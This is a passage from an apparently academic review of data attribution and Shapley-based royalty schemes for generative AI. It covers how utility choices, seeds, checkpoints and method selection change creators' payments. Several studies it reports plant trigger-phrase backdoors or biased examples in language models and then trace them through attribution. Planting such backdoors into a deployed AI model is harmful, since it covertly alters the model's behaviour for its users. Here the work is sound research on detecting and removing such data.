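The choice of behaviour to measure also had a large effect on attribution results for a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 school science questions. They gave wrong answers to 500 of the questions and paired another 500 with explanations from other questions. Attribution methods found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94 when they measured the model's support for an answer. The same methods scored only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation, close to the 0.10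 expected from guessing. For a song, the corresponding choice might be between its melody and its lyrics, which could have different creators.

The same work also shows that attribution can succeed when researchers ask the right question. In another test, 500 planted examples taught the model to give wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. The researchers deleted the 10% of training examples that one method, TracIn, ranked highest for the answer's logit. After retraining, the model gave the planted answer 5% of the time instead of 81%.

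### Averages and data that the model makes itself

Using the average in the formula above is also a choice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identify training examples that drastically change the distribution of a model's behaviour over training runs without necessarily changing its mean. For instance, a work might make a certain style very strong in some runs and very weak in others, leaving its average strength the same. The work's creator would earn nothing if payment were based on the mean, but could earn a lot if it were based on the whole distribution.

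The training process becomes harder to specify when a model helps to produce its own training data. Developers often have a model write many answers, score them, and train it further on the results. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes two measures of an earlier item's contribution. Both involve a model altered by changing that item's role in training. In the first, the altered model is trained on the original later data. In the second, it produces new data. The two measures can have opposite signs, so an item can count as helpful under one and harmful under the other.

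A creator who asks what the model would have been like without her work presumably means the version in which later data would have changed too. The paper proves that knowing how the model would respond to every possible set of fixed later data is not enough, in general, to work this out. It can be worked out in simpler settings, where the model affects later data only through actions whose probabilities are known. For other models, an auditor with a full training log could verify the measure that holds later data fixed and still be unable to compute the one the creator cares about.

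### Scores that agree about which model is better

Payments based on semivalues also depend on the choice of utility function. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, call the utility functions that are equally defensible for a task an "ambiguity set" and measure how much a contributor's value varies across it. One such set contains all the scores that rank models in the same order. For example, mean squared error (the average of the squares of a model's errors) and its square root belong to the same set, because a developer choosing between two models would pick the same one with either.

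The two scores can still give different royalties. Suppose X, Y and Z supply data, and models trained on each combination make these errors:

| Contributors | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| X | 81 | 9 |
| Y | 64 | 8 |
| Z | 25 | 5 |
| X and Y | 49 | 7 |
| X and Z | 4 | 2 |
| Y and Z | 16 | 4 |
| X, Y and Z | 1 | 1 |

If the utility is the reduction in error compared with having no contributors, the shares are:

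| Rule | Score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Mean squared error | 17.5% | 20.0% | 62.5% |
| Shapley | Square root | 22.2% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Leave-one-out | Mean squared error | 22.7% | 4.5% | 72.7% |
| Leave-one-out | Square root | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |

Under the Shapley value, X and Y swap ranks because squaring gives large errors more weight. This favours Y, whose data is more useful when there is little else to train on. Under leave-one-out the order stays the same, as Diehl and Wilson note it does for any two scores that rank models alike, but Y's share still more than doubles. Likewise, the perfect agreement between loss and soft margin in the FashionMNIST test guarantees the same ranking but not the same payments.

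The defensible scores often do not even rank models in the same order. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compared Shapley values based on accuracy with values based on the F1-score, another standard measure for classifiers, on eight public datasets. The two rankings nearly matched on a breast cancer dataset, with a $\tau$ of 0.95. On a credit dataset $\tau$ was −0.47, which means that most pairs of data points were in opposite orders. The Banzhaf value was usually much steadier and reached 0.87 on the credit data, but on one dataset it did worse than the Shapley value, at 0.40 against 0.67. These experiments valued single data points in small training sets, so they do not establish how large the differences would be for whole catalogues.

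### Very small training sets

The Shapley value also requires scores for models that nobody would build. It gives every size of training set the same total weight. With 10,000 contributors, sets of fewer than 1,000 get a tenth of the weight, but they can account for more than a tenth of a contributor's value because the first works a model learns from often improve it most.

Diehl and Wilson describe an analyst who fits a standard linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a method that gives a unique solution, or treat such small sets as worth no more than an empty set. Both choices are reasonable, and neither changes the model that the business uses. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package for data valuation, ignores sets of fewer than five items by default, whatever the task.

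These decisions can change payouts a lot. In the three-creator example, treating a model trained on just one creator as worthless would change the Shapley shares from a third each to 28% for A, 28% for B and 44% for C. Diehl and Wilson tested the same kind of rule on real datasets. They counted sets below a minimum size as untrained, and varied that minimum from zero to 10% of the data. On a credit dataset, the gap between a typical person's best and worst result was about five times the average payout, and for some people up to 15 times. Sampling error may account for part of this gap, because they estimated the values from samples and looked for the extremes.

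Other semivalues reduce the problem by giving less weight to very small sets of contributors. The Banzhaf value weights every set equally, and since most sets contain about half of the contributors, very small sets get little of the total weight. Leave-one-out doesn't use them at all. But the Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as the Shapley rankings when the researchers changed the score instead, and under leave-one-out, creators earn little or nothing for material that somebody else duplicates.

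The problem in these experiments is less serious for the Shapley Royalty Share, which divides money among a few large owners and starts from a model trained on public-domain material. Even with only one owner's work added, the model could work. Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the public-domain collection, and a larger collection would reduce payments to owners whose work resembles it.

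### How a valuer can choose the result

Whoever computes the shares can exploit this freedom, most simply by computing them under several defensible utility functions and publishing the result that pays a favoured group most. In the example above, a platform that owns Y's catalogue would choose mean squared error, and the choice would not look suspicious. Contributors can manipulate the shares only by changing what they submit.

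Diehl and Wilson show that the search takes little computation compared with calculating the values. Where each size of small training set can have its own rule, the valuer can pick the best rule for each size separately, because a semivalue is a sum over sizes. This avoids searching through all the combinations, whose number grows exponentially. Another of their ambiguity sets concerns how heavily to penalise false alarms relative to missed cases. The score changes linearly with this penalty, so a group's total value is highest at one end of the allowed range, and the valuer only has to check the two ends. In their experiments, a valuer could also raise the total for randomly chosen groups of contributors, without some members' losses cancelling out others' gains.

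A valuer who mixes criteria has similar power. If the utility is $u = \nu u^A + (1-\nu) u^B$, then every contributor's value is the same mixture of their values under $u^A$ and $u^B$. Suppose a platform scores a music model on sound quality ($u^A$) and variety ($u^B$). It can then raise $\nu$ to move money towards contributors who help with sound quality. Tamine and colleagues detect when this matters with a robustness measure based on how far the weights have to move, on average, before a given number of pairs of contributors change order. The measure takes almost no extra computing once the values for each criterion are available, so an auditor could reasonably demand it.

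Even routine data preparation can change the measured values. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, filled gaps in nine datasets using 12 common techniques and recalculated the values. For one pair of techniques, the Shapley rankings of the same data points had a $\tau$ of only 0.32. They warn that a buyer who controls such design choices could adjust prices at the data owners' expense.

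### Noise in the validation set

A utility function that scores the whole model also needs a validation set, the material used to test the model. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the validation set and left the training data unchanged. The training items' values moved consistently towards zero rather than up and down at random. The average fell, the spread narrowed, and fewer items had positive values.

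The experiments used nearest-neighbour models, which classify an item by its most similar training items. Noise changes which training items those are. When a validation item is near the boundary between two classes, the noise makes positive and negative contributions cancel out. When the item is far from the boundary, the noise makes differences in credit less sharp and leaves fewer training items with a positive total.

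If every value shrank by the same proportion, the shares would not change. The loss of positive values is more serious, because a scheme that pays only for positive values would divide the same pool among fewer people. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread and proportion of positive values, and it worked well on six real datasets. But the correction needs results from the noise-free validation set, and anyone who has those could normally base payments on them directly.

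Large generative models do not work like nearest-neighbour classifiers, so the same compression might not occur. The choice of test material would still matter. A platform that values catalogues using a sample of generated songs will favour pianists if the sample contains a lot of piano music.

### What the Shapley axioms settle

The Shapley value was designed to be fair, and it is the only rule that meets Ghorbani and Zou's three conditions and also makes the values sum to the total. But these four axioms, as Wang and colleagues set them out, take the utility function as given, so they do not determine which score to use.

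Any division of money is the Shapley value of some utility function. To give X 90% and Y 10%, one can choose a function that scores X alone at 90, Y alone at 10 and both together at 100. Their Shapley values are then 90 and 10. The axioms rule out a great deal, but only once the utility function is fixed.

The axiom about the total is also less relevant than it looks. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that it comes from settings where the total can be transferred between people, as money can. A royalty pool is money, but the Shapley value usually divides accuracy or log-likelihood. Converting those shares into payments requires assuming that a creator with 20% of the log-likelihood should get 20% of the money, and none of the axioms supports that assumption.

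Music streaming has the same problem even though its data is far better. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) compares three ways to divide subscription revenue when the platform knows every stream. Suppose two subscribers each pay \$10. One plays a pop star 90 times and a jazz trio 10 times, and the other plays only the jazz trio, 10 times. The pro-rata method divides all the money in proportion to total streams, so the pop star gets \$16.36. The user-centric method divides each subscriber's payment in proportion to that subscriber's own streams, so the pop star gets \$9. The Shapley method splits each payment equally among the artists the subscriber played, so the pop star gets \$5.

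The Shapley method here depends on valuing a group of artists by the payments of subscribers who listen only to them, which ignores how often anyone listens. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero note that other indicators for streaming platforms are also Shapley values, each for a different game. The same kind of choice arises with methods that explain which features of an input affected a model's prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which of two such methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

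### Fixing the choice by agreement

Streaming platforms have paid artists for years without proving that their formula is the one true measure of an artist's value. A contract or statute could likewise specify the behaviour, the intervention, the training process, the utility function and the validation set. Diehl and Wilson say that the axioms gain practical legitimacy only through agreement among the people affected, and they suggest consensus procedures or regulatory standards to limit the acceptable choices. Naggita and LaChance propose a standard disclosure form for recording the method used to compute the values.

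This is a good reply to the charge of manipulation, provided the parties fix the rule before they know what payments it would produce. Disclosure alone is weaker, because a valuer can disclose a utility function and still have chosen it for its results. After the first year of payments, however, everyone can estimate who would gain from a change. A large label or developer can also simulate the alternatives before negotiating, while an individual songwriter probably cannot.

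If agreement determines the utility function, as the reply assumes, a creator's 17% share comes from a rule that could reasonably have given 22%, so it doesn't establish what the creator contributed. The creator has to accept that share only if the agreement or the law requires it. The parties could equally agree on a simpler rule, such as a fixed amount per work, so paying by influence must have some other advantage to justify its cost. It might, for example, encourage people to supply material that improves models. Naggita and LaChance suggest that in many practical settings it may be easier to pay people fairly and consistently by setting values in advance, independently of the model's performance.

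Agreeing on a definition of influence removes specification mismatch but not approximation error. Once a platform and its artists choose a streaming formula, an auditor can check the payments by counting streams. Checking an exact Shapley value would require retraining the model many times. A contract could avoid this by defining the share as whatever a named program calculates from a named checkpoint. Nobody could then call the result inaccurate, but the payment would no longer depend on whether removing the work would have changed the model.

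## Retraining experiments on seeds, data order and checkpoints

A contract can determine creators' payments by naming one program and one checkpoint. But another training run on the same works, or a later checkpoint of the same run, might have given a creator a very different amount. Researchers measure this variation by training models repeatedly on the same data and comparing the attribution scores.

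Suppose a creator's share of a \$10 million pool averages 2% over many possible training runs, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point (an invented figure). The creator's expected payment is \$200,000, with a standard deviation of \$100,000. If the shares follow a bell curve, the creator would receive less than \$100,000 in about one run in six. Most experiments report how well rankings agree between runs, which has to be converted into an estimate of how much payments would vary.

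### Seeds in small image classifiers

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues measured leave-one-out influence for every pairing of a training image with a test image in two small datasets. One had 150 training images of handwritten digits and the other had 500 photographs of objects. For each training image they compared 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it, using ten training runs of each kind and the last five checkpoints of each run. They then calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an average difference at least that large. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05. The averages over all pairs were:

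| What differed between runs | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order and composition of batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Varying the starting parameters caused more of the noise than varying the batches. Most digit images had a consistent influence as long as every run started from the same parameters. A typical photograph had no detectable influence whether or not the runs shared starting parameters, although a minority of pairs showed a stable effect.

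The measurements were noisier for more complex models. When only the batches varied, the average p-value on the digits was 0.025 for a two-layer network and 0.370 for a three-layer one. It was 0.786 for a vision transformer, which has a more complex design, even though the researchers trained only about 600,000 of its parameters, roughly as many as the three-layer network has.

One of the approximate methods, which compares only the directions of two gradients, gave an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while actual retraining gave 0.331. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. Payments based on such a method would look reproducible to an auditor, even though the effect they are supposed to reward changes from run to run.

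Another 2023 paper, Jiachen T. Wang and Ruoxi Jia's *Data Banzhaf*, looked for a semivalue that is more robust to noise. According to *f-INE*, *Data Banzhaf* found that randomness in training can make rankings of data by value highly inconsistent. It recommended the Banzhaf value for having the largest safety margin, which is roughly how much noise it takes to make two contributors swap places in a ranking.

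The number of models behind each value helps to explain why. Suppose there are ten contributors, and each model's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A leave-one-out value compares two models, so its error is about 1.4 points. The Shapley value uses all 1,024 possible models, which reduces the error to about 0.2 points, but it gives a lot of weight to the few models with very small or very large groups of contributors. The Banzhaf value weights all 1,024 models equally, which reduces the error to about 0.06 points.

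### Data order and lists of top works

*f-INE* describes two training runs of a small network on handwritten digits that differed only in the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Swapping them led to the effect mentioned earlier, where an example scored lower when it came later in training.

The researchers also trained the network with several random data orderings and compared the examples each method ranked as most influential. They measured overlap as the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on either, so two top-ten lists with five examples in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 33%. They tested influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, which adds up how well the gradients of a training item and an output align at several checkpoints. All three had low overlap. If a scheme paid only for the ten highest-scoring works for each song, an overlap of 33% would mean that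 changing the data order replaces half the works whose creators get paid.

Seeds can also change whether an attribution method appears to work at all. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, during reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored answers. After a short warm-up, Nautiyal gave a bonus to some early answers that contained a made-up word, to teach the model to use that word whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. An attribution method should then score answers with the word above answers without it. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

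The model also assigned the highest probabilities to answers containing the word, so Nautiyal corrected for this. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the answers by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour in question.

| Seed | Final test prompts that produced the word | Gradient direction | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.629 | 0.737 |

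Anyone with only the first run would conclude that gradient direction is useless and gradient size works well. The second run suggests the opposite. Nautiyal then drew new answers from the seed 1 model without retraining it, and the result for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is consistent with chance.

The rewarded answers did have a detectable effect. In a closely matched earlier set of runs, Nautiyal removed them and retrained the model. The behaviour weakened by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing random answers changed nothing. The effect had the same direction on every seed but varied in size. Some of that variation may come from the test, which had only 20 prompts, so a difference of 15 points is three prompts.

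A royalty scheme would probably average measured influence over thousands of outputs, which would remove most of the noise from randomly sampling outputs but not the variation between training runs, because all the outputs come from the same trained model.

### Steadier scores, and what they are worth in money

Some results are better. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 artificial prediction tasks to make predictions from tables of data. They scored each task's influence on the model's average performance on 22 real datasets, repeated the scoring with different seeds and checkpoints, and calculated the rank correlation between the results. They also added up the scores of tasks generated by the same mechanism, such as one that introduces missing values.

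| Method | Individual tasks | Grouped by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

These figures are much better than the digit and photograph results would suggest, probably partly because Bouadi and colleagues measured influence on average performance over many datasets, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked at one test image at a time. Bouadi and colleagues also compared estimates with each other, and an estimate can be steadier than the effect it estimates, as the overconfident method showed. Stable scores can also be poor guides to influence. The similarity scores in the table were fairly stable at 0.70, but removing the 10% of tasks they ranked highest made the model perform marginally better.

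If a score is the true contribution plus independent noise, the correlation between two runs' scores equals the informativeness of each, as Zhang and colleagues use the term. At a correlation of 0.85, about 15% of the variation in scores is noise. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the average over many runs is the true contribution.

Even a correlation of 0.85 between runs, the best result for individual tasks in the table, allows large errors in individual payments. Suppose 50 payees split a \$10 million pool, and their true shares average 2% with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. If every share also has a between-run error of 1 point, the correlation between two runs is 0.85, yet a payee with an average share could receive \$200,000 give or take \$100,000. A high correlation mostly reflects the large gaps between big and small payees, which noise of this size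 rarely reverses.

### How influence changes during training

The choice of checkpoint can change a work's score for a different reason than the choice of seed does. The model learns different things at different times, so a work that helps at one stage may interfere at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of when this should happen and tests it by retraining.

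One way to measure influence is to make many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint and record each copy's loss on each item. If the losses on two items tend to rise and fall together across the copies, giving one item more weight in training helps the model with the other. If one loss tends to rise when the other falls, giving one item more weight makes the model worse on the other. This measure is the covariance between the two losses and, unlike the classical influence function, is well defined at any checkpoint.

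Suppose the model is changing from one way of solving a problem to another, and a fraction $\pi$ of the altered copies already use the new way. The covariance between the losses on items $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = \text{average covariance within each way} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in the average loss on item $i$ between the two ways. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when the copies are evenly split and close to zero when nearly all of them use the same way. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and the peak is highest for items on which the two ways differ most.

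The same formula shows how the sign can change. Suppose the covariance within each way is −0.3 and the new way lowers the loss on both items by 2. The total covariance is then about −0.26 when 1% of the copies use the new way, +0.7 when 50% do, and about −0.26 again when 99% do. A negative total means the items hinder each other rather than help, so a payee's score could go from negative to positive and back without any change to the works or the training set.

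The theory describes an idealised form of learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that how it connects to ordinary training is still an open problem. They first tested it on a simple network that learns the features of eight living things, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learns to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. While it is learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helps it learn the sparrow's features. Once it starts separating mammals from birds, training on the dog interferes with learning the sparrow's features, most strongly as the distinction forms.

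Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining without the dog and following the losses on the other items throughout the run. The results showed the same pattern of peaks and sign changes as the estimates, although the researchers had chosen the estimator settings that agreed best with retraining. In a second experiment, they removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, at different points in a 10,000-pass run. The removal affected the cat most around pass 6,000, where the estimated influence also peaked, and affected the sparrow most at an earlier point.

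The researchers then studied Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model with many published checkpoints. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence of text that repeats an earlier sequence on other such text increased steadily until about step 30,000, then declined. This matches earlier findings about when Pythia models develop the ability to continue a repeated sequence.

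Lee and colleagues tested whether the timing of training data has a causal effect on what a 3-million-parameter language model learns. They gave repeated patterns four times their normal weight for 500 steps, starting at different points in a run of 15,000 steps. Without the extra weight, the part of the model that continues repeated sequences formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight around step 4,000 or 5,000 made it form as early as step 5,000, but extra weight near the beginning delayed it or prevented it from forming properly. All the runs shared one seed, starting parameters and data order, so the experiment cannot show whether the sensitive period would come at the same time with a different seed.

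Methods that add up a work's contributions over the whole training run, such as In-Run Data Shapley, don't depend on a single checkpoint. But Lee and colleagues point out that positive and negative contributions from different stages can cancel out in the sum. A work that was essential early on and a hindrance later could have the same total as one that never had any effect. That total may be a fair measure of the work's overall effect, but its creator would probably find it hard to accept.

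### When a product is updated

Companies replace their models often, and an update can change a payee's share. If the company releases a later checkpoint from the same run, the payee's influence may have risen, fallen or changed sign. If it trains a new model from scratch, the new seed also changes the share at random. In the \$10 million example, the difference between a payee's payments from two independent runs has a standard deviation of about \$141,000. A payee whose payment fell from \$250,000 for one version to \$110,000 for the next would have no good reason to think that the works or their competition had changed.

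New training data can also reduce a share for legitimate reasons, for example if the company has licensed a second catalogue in the same style. The payee would want to know whether a lower payment reflects this or just the seed. Suppose the new data reduces the payee's average share from 2% to 1.5%, a drop worth \$50,000. An auditor would need about 32 training runs on each version of the data to distinguish that drop from noise with the usual 95% confidence.

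A developer could abuse its choice of which model to release. If it trained 16 equally good candidates and released the one that gave a particular creator the smallest share, that creator's expected share would fall from 2% to about 0.2%, or roughly \$23,000. With a fixed pool, the developer gains nothing from this unless it has a stake in another catalogue. A contract could prevent it by requiring the developer to choose the model before anyone calculates the shares.

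Contracts could also specify how to handle ordinary updates. Recalculating the share at every release keeps it close to the current model but exposes the payee to the full noise each time. Fixing the share for several years makes the payee's income predictable but preserves any random error from the first run. Averaging the shares from successive releases is a reasonable compromise, and it requires no extra training because the company trains those models anyway. Averaging four independent releases reduces the error in the example to \$50,000, but the payment then responds slowly when a catalogue's actual contribution changes.

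### The size of the models

None of these experiments trained a frontier model twice from scratch. The image classifiers were tiny. The largest language model in the checkpoint experiments had 14 million parameters, and Nautiyal's had 1.5 billion. In *f-INE*, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, but they used a small dataset and trained only a small set of added parameters. All three runs therefore started from the same pretrained model, which removes the differences in starting parameters that caused the most trouble for Nguyen and colleagues.

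How the noise would change at a larger scale is hard to predict. More complex models were noisier in the image experiments, but when Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the training set, the variation in scores first rose and then fell, because each image's influence became small. A large catalogue in a huge training set might have a stable share even if no single song in it does, or its effect might be so small that the noise still matters. The 1-point error in the \$10 million example could be far too high or far too low for a commercial model, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

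### Averaging over runs

The most obvious remedy is to train several models and average the shares. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, show that averaging $m$ independent Shapley values divides the variance by $m$, and therefore the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$. The randomness in their work comes from which records each party supplies, but the same rule applies to independent training runs. Averaging 16 runs therefore cuts the error in the \$10 million example from \$100,000 to \$25,000.

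If one training run costs \$2 million, the 15 extra runs would cost \$30 million, three times the royalty pool. Halving the error again, to \$12,500, would take 64 runs. Averaging over checkpoints of one run costs much less but reduces the error less, because the checkpoints share a seed and tend to have the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 16 checkpoints reduces the error to about \$73,000, and adding more would never bring it below about \$71,000.

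*SCARV* (2026) tested averaging on several collections of short texts. It ranked the training texts with simple scores, such as the model's loss on each one, and measured the rank correlation between seeds before and after taking the median of five runs:

| Dataset and score | One run | Median of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, loss | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| SST-2, loss | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| MRPC, loss | 0.81 | 0.92 |
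| MNLI, TracIn-style | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Most of these models were simple classifiers based on word frequencies, but fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, produced similar patterns. Scores that had been unstable improved greatly, but five runs did not make all of them reliable. If the noise averages out in the usual way, raising the first correlation from 0.33 to 0.95 would take about 38 runs.

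Averaging makes a score more stable but not necessarily more accurate. In *SCARV*'s tests, the combined rankings sometimes agreed with leave-one-out better than the original rankings and sometimes worse. The problem was more serious in Nguyen and colleagues' digit experiment, where none of the approximate methods they tested gave scores that correlated with the average leave-one-out influence, even after averaging over 50 models. More runs would have made those scores more precise, but they would still have been estimates of the wrong quantity.

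Averaging over 16 runs also bases the payment mostly on models that were never deployed. Suppose the creator's share in the deployed model was 3%. The Payment based on the average would be about \$200,000, while the deployed model's share would justify \$300,000. If the contract is meant to reward contributions to the deployed model, the differences between runs aren't errors, and averaging over them makes the payment less accurate. A payment based on the average of 16 runs, including the deployed one, would typically differ by about \$97,000 from one based on the deployed model alone.

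Averaging across seeds is still defensible if the parties see the seed as an accident that should not affect anyone's income. It also gives creators a more predictable incentive, since nobody knows the seed when deciding whether to license a work. A contract should specify whether payment is based on the average or the deployed run, because more computing will not make the two agree.

### Paying for rare effects

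An average can hide important differences between creators. *f-INE* describes two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is 0.1% in both cases. A developer who will retrain only once should remove the first, because removing the second will probably achieve nothing, but one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

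The same applies to helpful works. Suppose one creator's work always adds 0.1% and another's adds 1% in one run out of ten. If they are paid by the average across runs, they earn the same. If they are paid by the deployed run, the second creator usually gets nothing, but one time in ten gets 91% of their combined pay. If the developer trains ten models and releases the best, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them benefits from the second creator's work, so that work adds about 0.65% to the released model on average, more than six times as much as the first creator's. The fair ratio between their payments therefore depends on how many models the developer trains, which creators would not normally know.

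Mlodozeniec and colleagues look at the whole distribution of results with and without the work. They suggest comparing the averages, comparing the variances, or using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results in one distribution would have to move to match the other. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly, but it made the model's predictions much less certain and produced the largest Wasserstein distance.

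They also estimated these changes without retraining, by differentiating through ordinary training runs. For a small network trained on data about concrete, the estimated distributions were closer to those from actual retraining than the original model's distribution was. The method is useful for finding data that makes a model unpredictable, but its results are hard to turn into royalties. A Wasserstein distance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a work helped or harmed the model. Someone would also have to decide how much a reduction in variance is worth compared with an improvement in the average.

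*f-INE* instead uses a hypothesis test to measure how easily a statistician could tell from the results of training whether a given work was in the training set. The statistician can see an effect that isn't there or miss one that is, and making one error less likely makes the other more likely. The full trade-off curve between these errors describes the work's influence. The curves for two works can cross, in which case neither work is simply more influential.

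*f-INE* gets back to a single number by using the fact that training consists of many small steps. It proves that, under certain conditions, the combined curve approaches the one for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are a distance $\mu$ apart. A $\mu$ of zero means no detectable influence. With a $\mu$ of 1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the work's presence about 26% of the time. But works like the one with a rare 1% effect don't fit two equal bell curves, and those works were the reason for considering the whole curve. The argument also works best when the steps are nearly alike, which is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that influence can change sign between stages.

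The method estimates $\mu$ from a single training run, with a second model to help remove trends. At many checkpoints, it compares the gradient of the output with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the work and one that does not. In the Llama experiment, the researchers added 50 biased examples about each of two political topics to the fine-tuning data and then tried to find them. For one topic, the top fifth of *f-INE*'s ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of an example's score, as a proportion of its average, was also 64% lower with *f-INE* than with LESS.

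That last comparison may overstate the improvement. A standard deviation is very large relative to the average when the average is close to zero. *f-INE* tries many cut-offs and keeps the largest value of $\mu$ it finds, which tends to push scores away from zero. This does little harm when the goal is to find suspicious data, as it was here, but in a royalty scheme it would mean paying people whose works had no influence.

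A simpler use of hypothesis tests would be to pay only the creators whose influence is statistically significant. This protects the pool from claims based on noise, but it disadvantages small contributors. Suppose 200 creators each have a true share of 0.5%, and the error is 1 percentage point. With the usual 5% threshold, only about 7% of them would qualify after a given run. They would divide the whole pool even though all 200 creators have equal true shares, and another seed would select a different group.

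### Grouping works

Combining works into larger units can reduce noise relative to payment without extra training. If 16 creators each have a 2% share and an independent error of 1 percentage point, their combined share is 32% with an error of 4 points. The error falls from half of the expected payment to an eighth. A large label therefore faces much less risk from the choice of seed than an independent songwriter, even if the method treats them identically.

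The evidence for grouping is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. In Bouadi and colleagues' study, grouping raised the correlation between runs only from 0.85 to 0.91 for the best method and from 0.70 to 0.72 for the worst, although the 5,000 tasks fell into far fewer groups. Errors within a group may have moved together, so adding up more tasks would not cancel them. Alternatively, the groups may have differed so little in true influence that even small errors could change their order. The groups were also quite unlike catalogues of separate payees, because they were mechanisms for generating data and one task could belong to several. The study therefore does not confirm the claim in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* that training randomness hardly affects whole catalogues.

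*SCARV* grouped duplicate and near-duplicate texts and moved their scores closer together. This is attractive for royalties because two almost identical songs should not earn very different amounts. But grouping added little once five runs were combined. The correlation for loss scores rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on MNLI and fell from 0.84 to 0.80 on SST-2. Grouping helped most when only a few runs were available or the groups captured real repetition in the data.

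If a group receives a stable payment but divides it by measured influence, each member's share is as noisy as before. Dividing it equally, or by the number of works each member supplied, avoids the noise but no longer rewards the members whose work had the most influence.

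## Comparison studies of attribution methods

Even if a payment scheme fixes the training run, the checkpoint and the grouping of works, the shares it pays still depend on the attribution method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how much 12 methods agree about the same model. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. They then compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

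The methods fall into four families based on the information they use. Four methods compare gradients, and one of these also uses the Hessian, as influence functions do. Three compare the model's internal states, two compare embeddings from separate models, and three, including BM25, compare wording.

### Agreement within and across families

Schoenegger and Roth describe the rank correlation between gradient scores and embedding similarity as negligible. Correlations were clearly high only between the two embedding methods. The plain gradient methods had a negligible correlation with the Hessian-adjusted method, although they all start from the same gradients.

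A second test gave better results. It uses one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The only pairs of methods with accuracy consistently above 75% were from the same family. Across families, only pairs of a wording method and an embedding method exceeded 65%. Accuracy within a family also depended on the task. For general instructions, scores from the Hessian-adjusted method and one of the other gradient methods correctly predicted each other's rankings only 56% of the time.

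The gradient methods could predict the Hessian-adjusted method's choices well but had almost no rank correlation with it, even though both tests depend on how many pairs the methods put in the same order. This is probably because the prediction test fits a separate rule for each output, and the rule can reverse a method's order if that predicts better. Two methods that agree on half of the outputs and rank documents in opposite orders on the other half would pass this test with an average correlation near zero. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that such methods agree on the relative importance of documents. That kind of agreement may be good enough for filtering data, but not for paying creators, because a work at the top of one method's list can be at the bottom of the other's.

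The methods agreed and disagreed in similar ways across models and tasks. When the researchers grouped the methods by similarity, the groupings for different models and tasks had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.80. Choosing another language model is therefore unlikely to make the families agree. Some of the disagreement arises because the families do not all estimate the same quantity, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, while the gradient and embedding methods more often matched documents with a similar structure or kind of answer.

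Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to find out which family of methods was right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could use their results to pick whichever method supports the claim about influence that they want to make. In a royalty dispute, each side could probably find a published method that favours it.

### From pairs to shares

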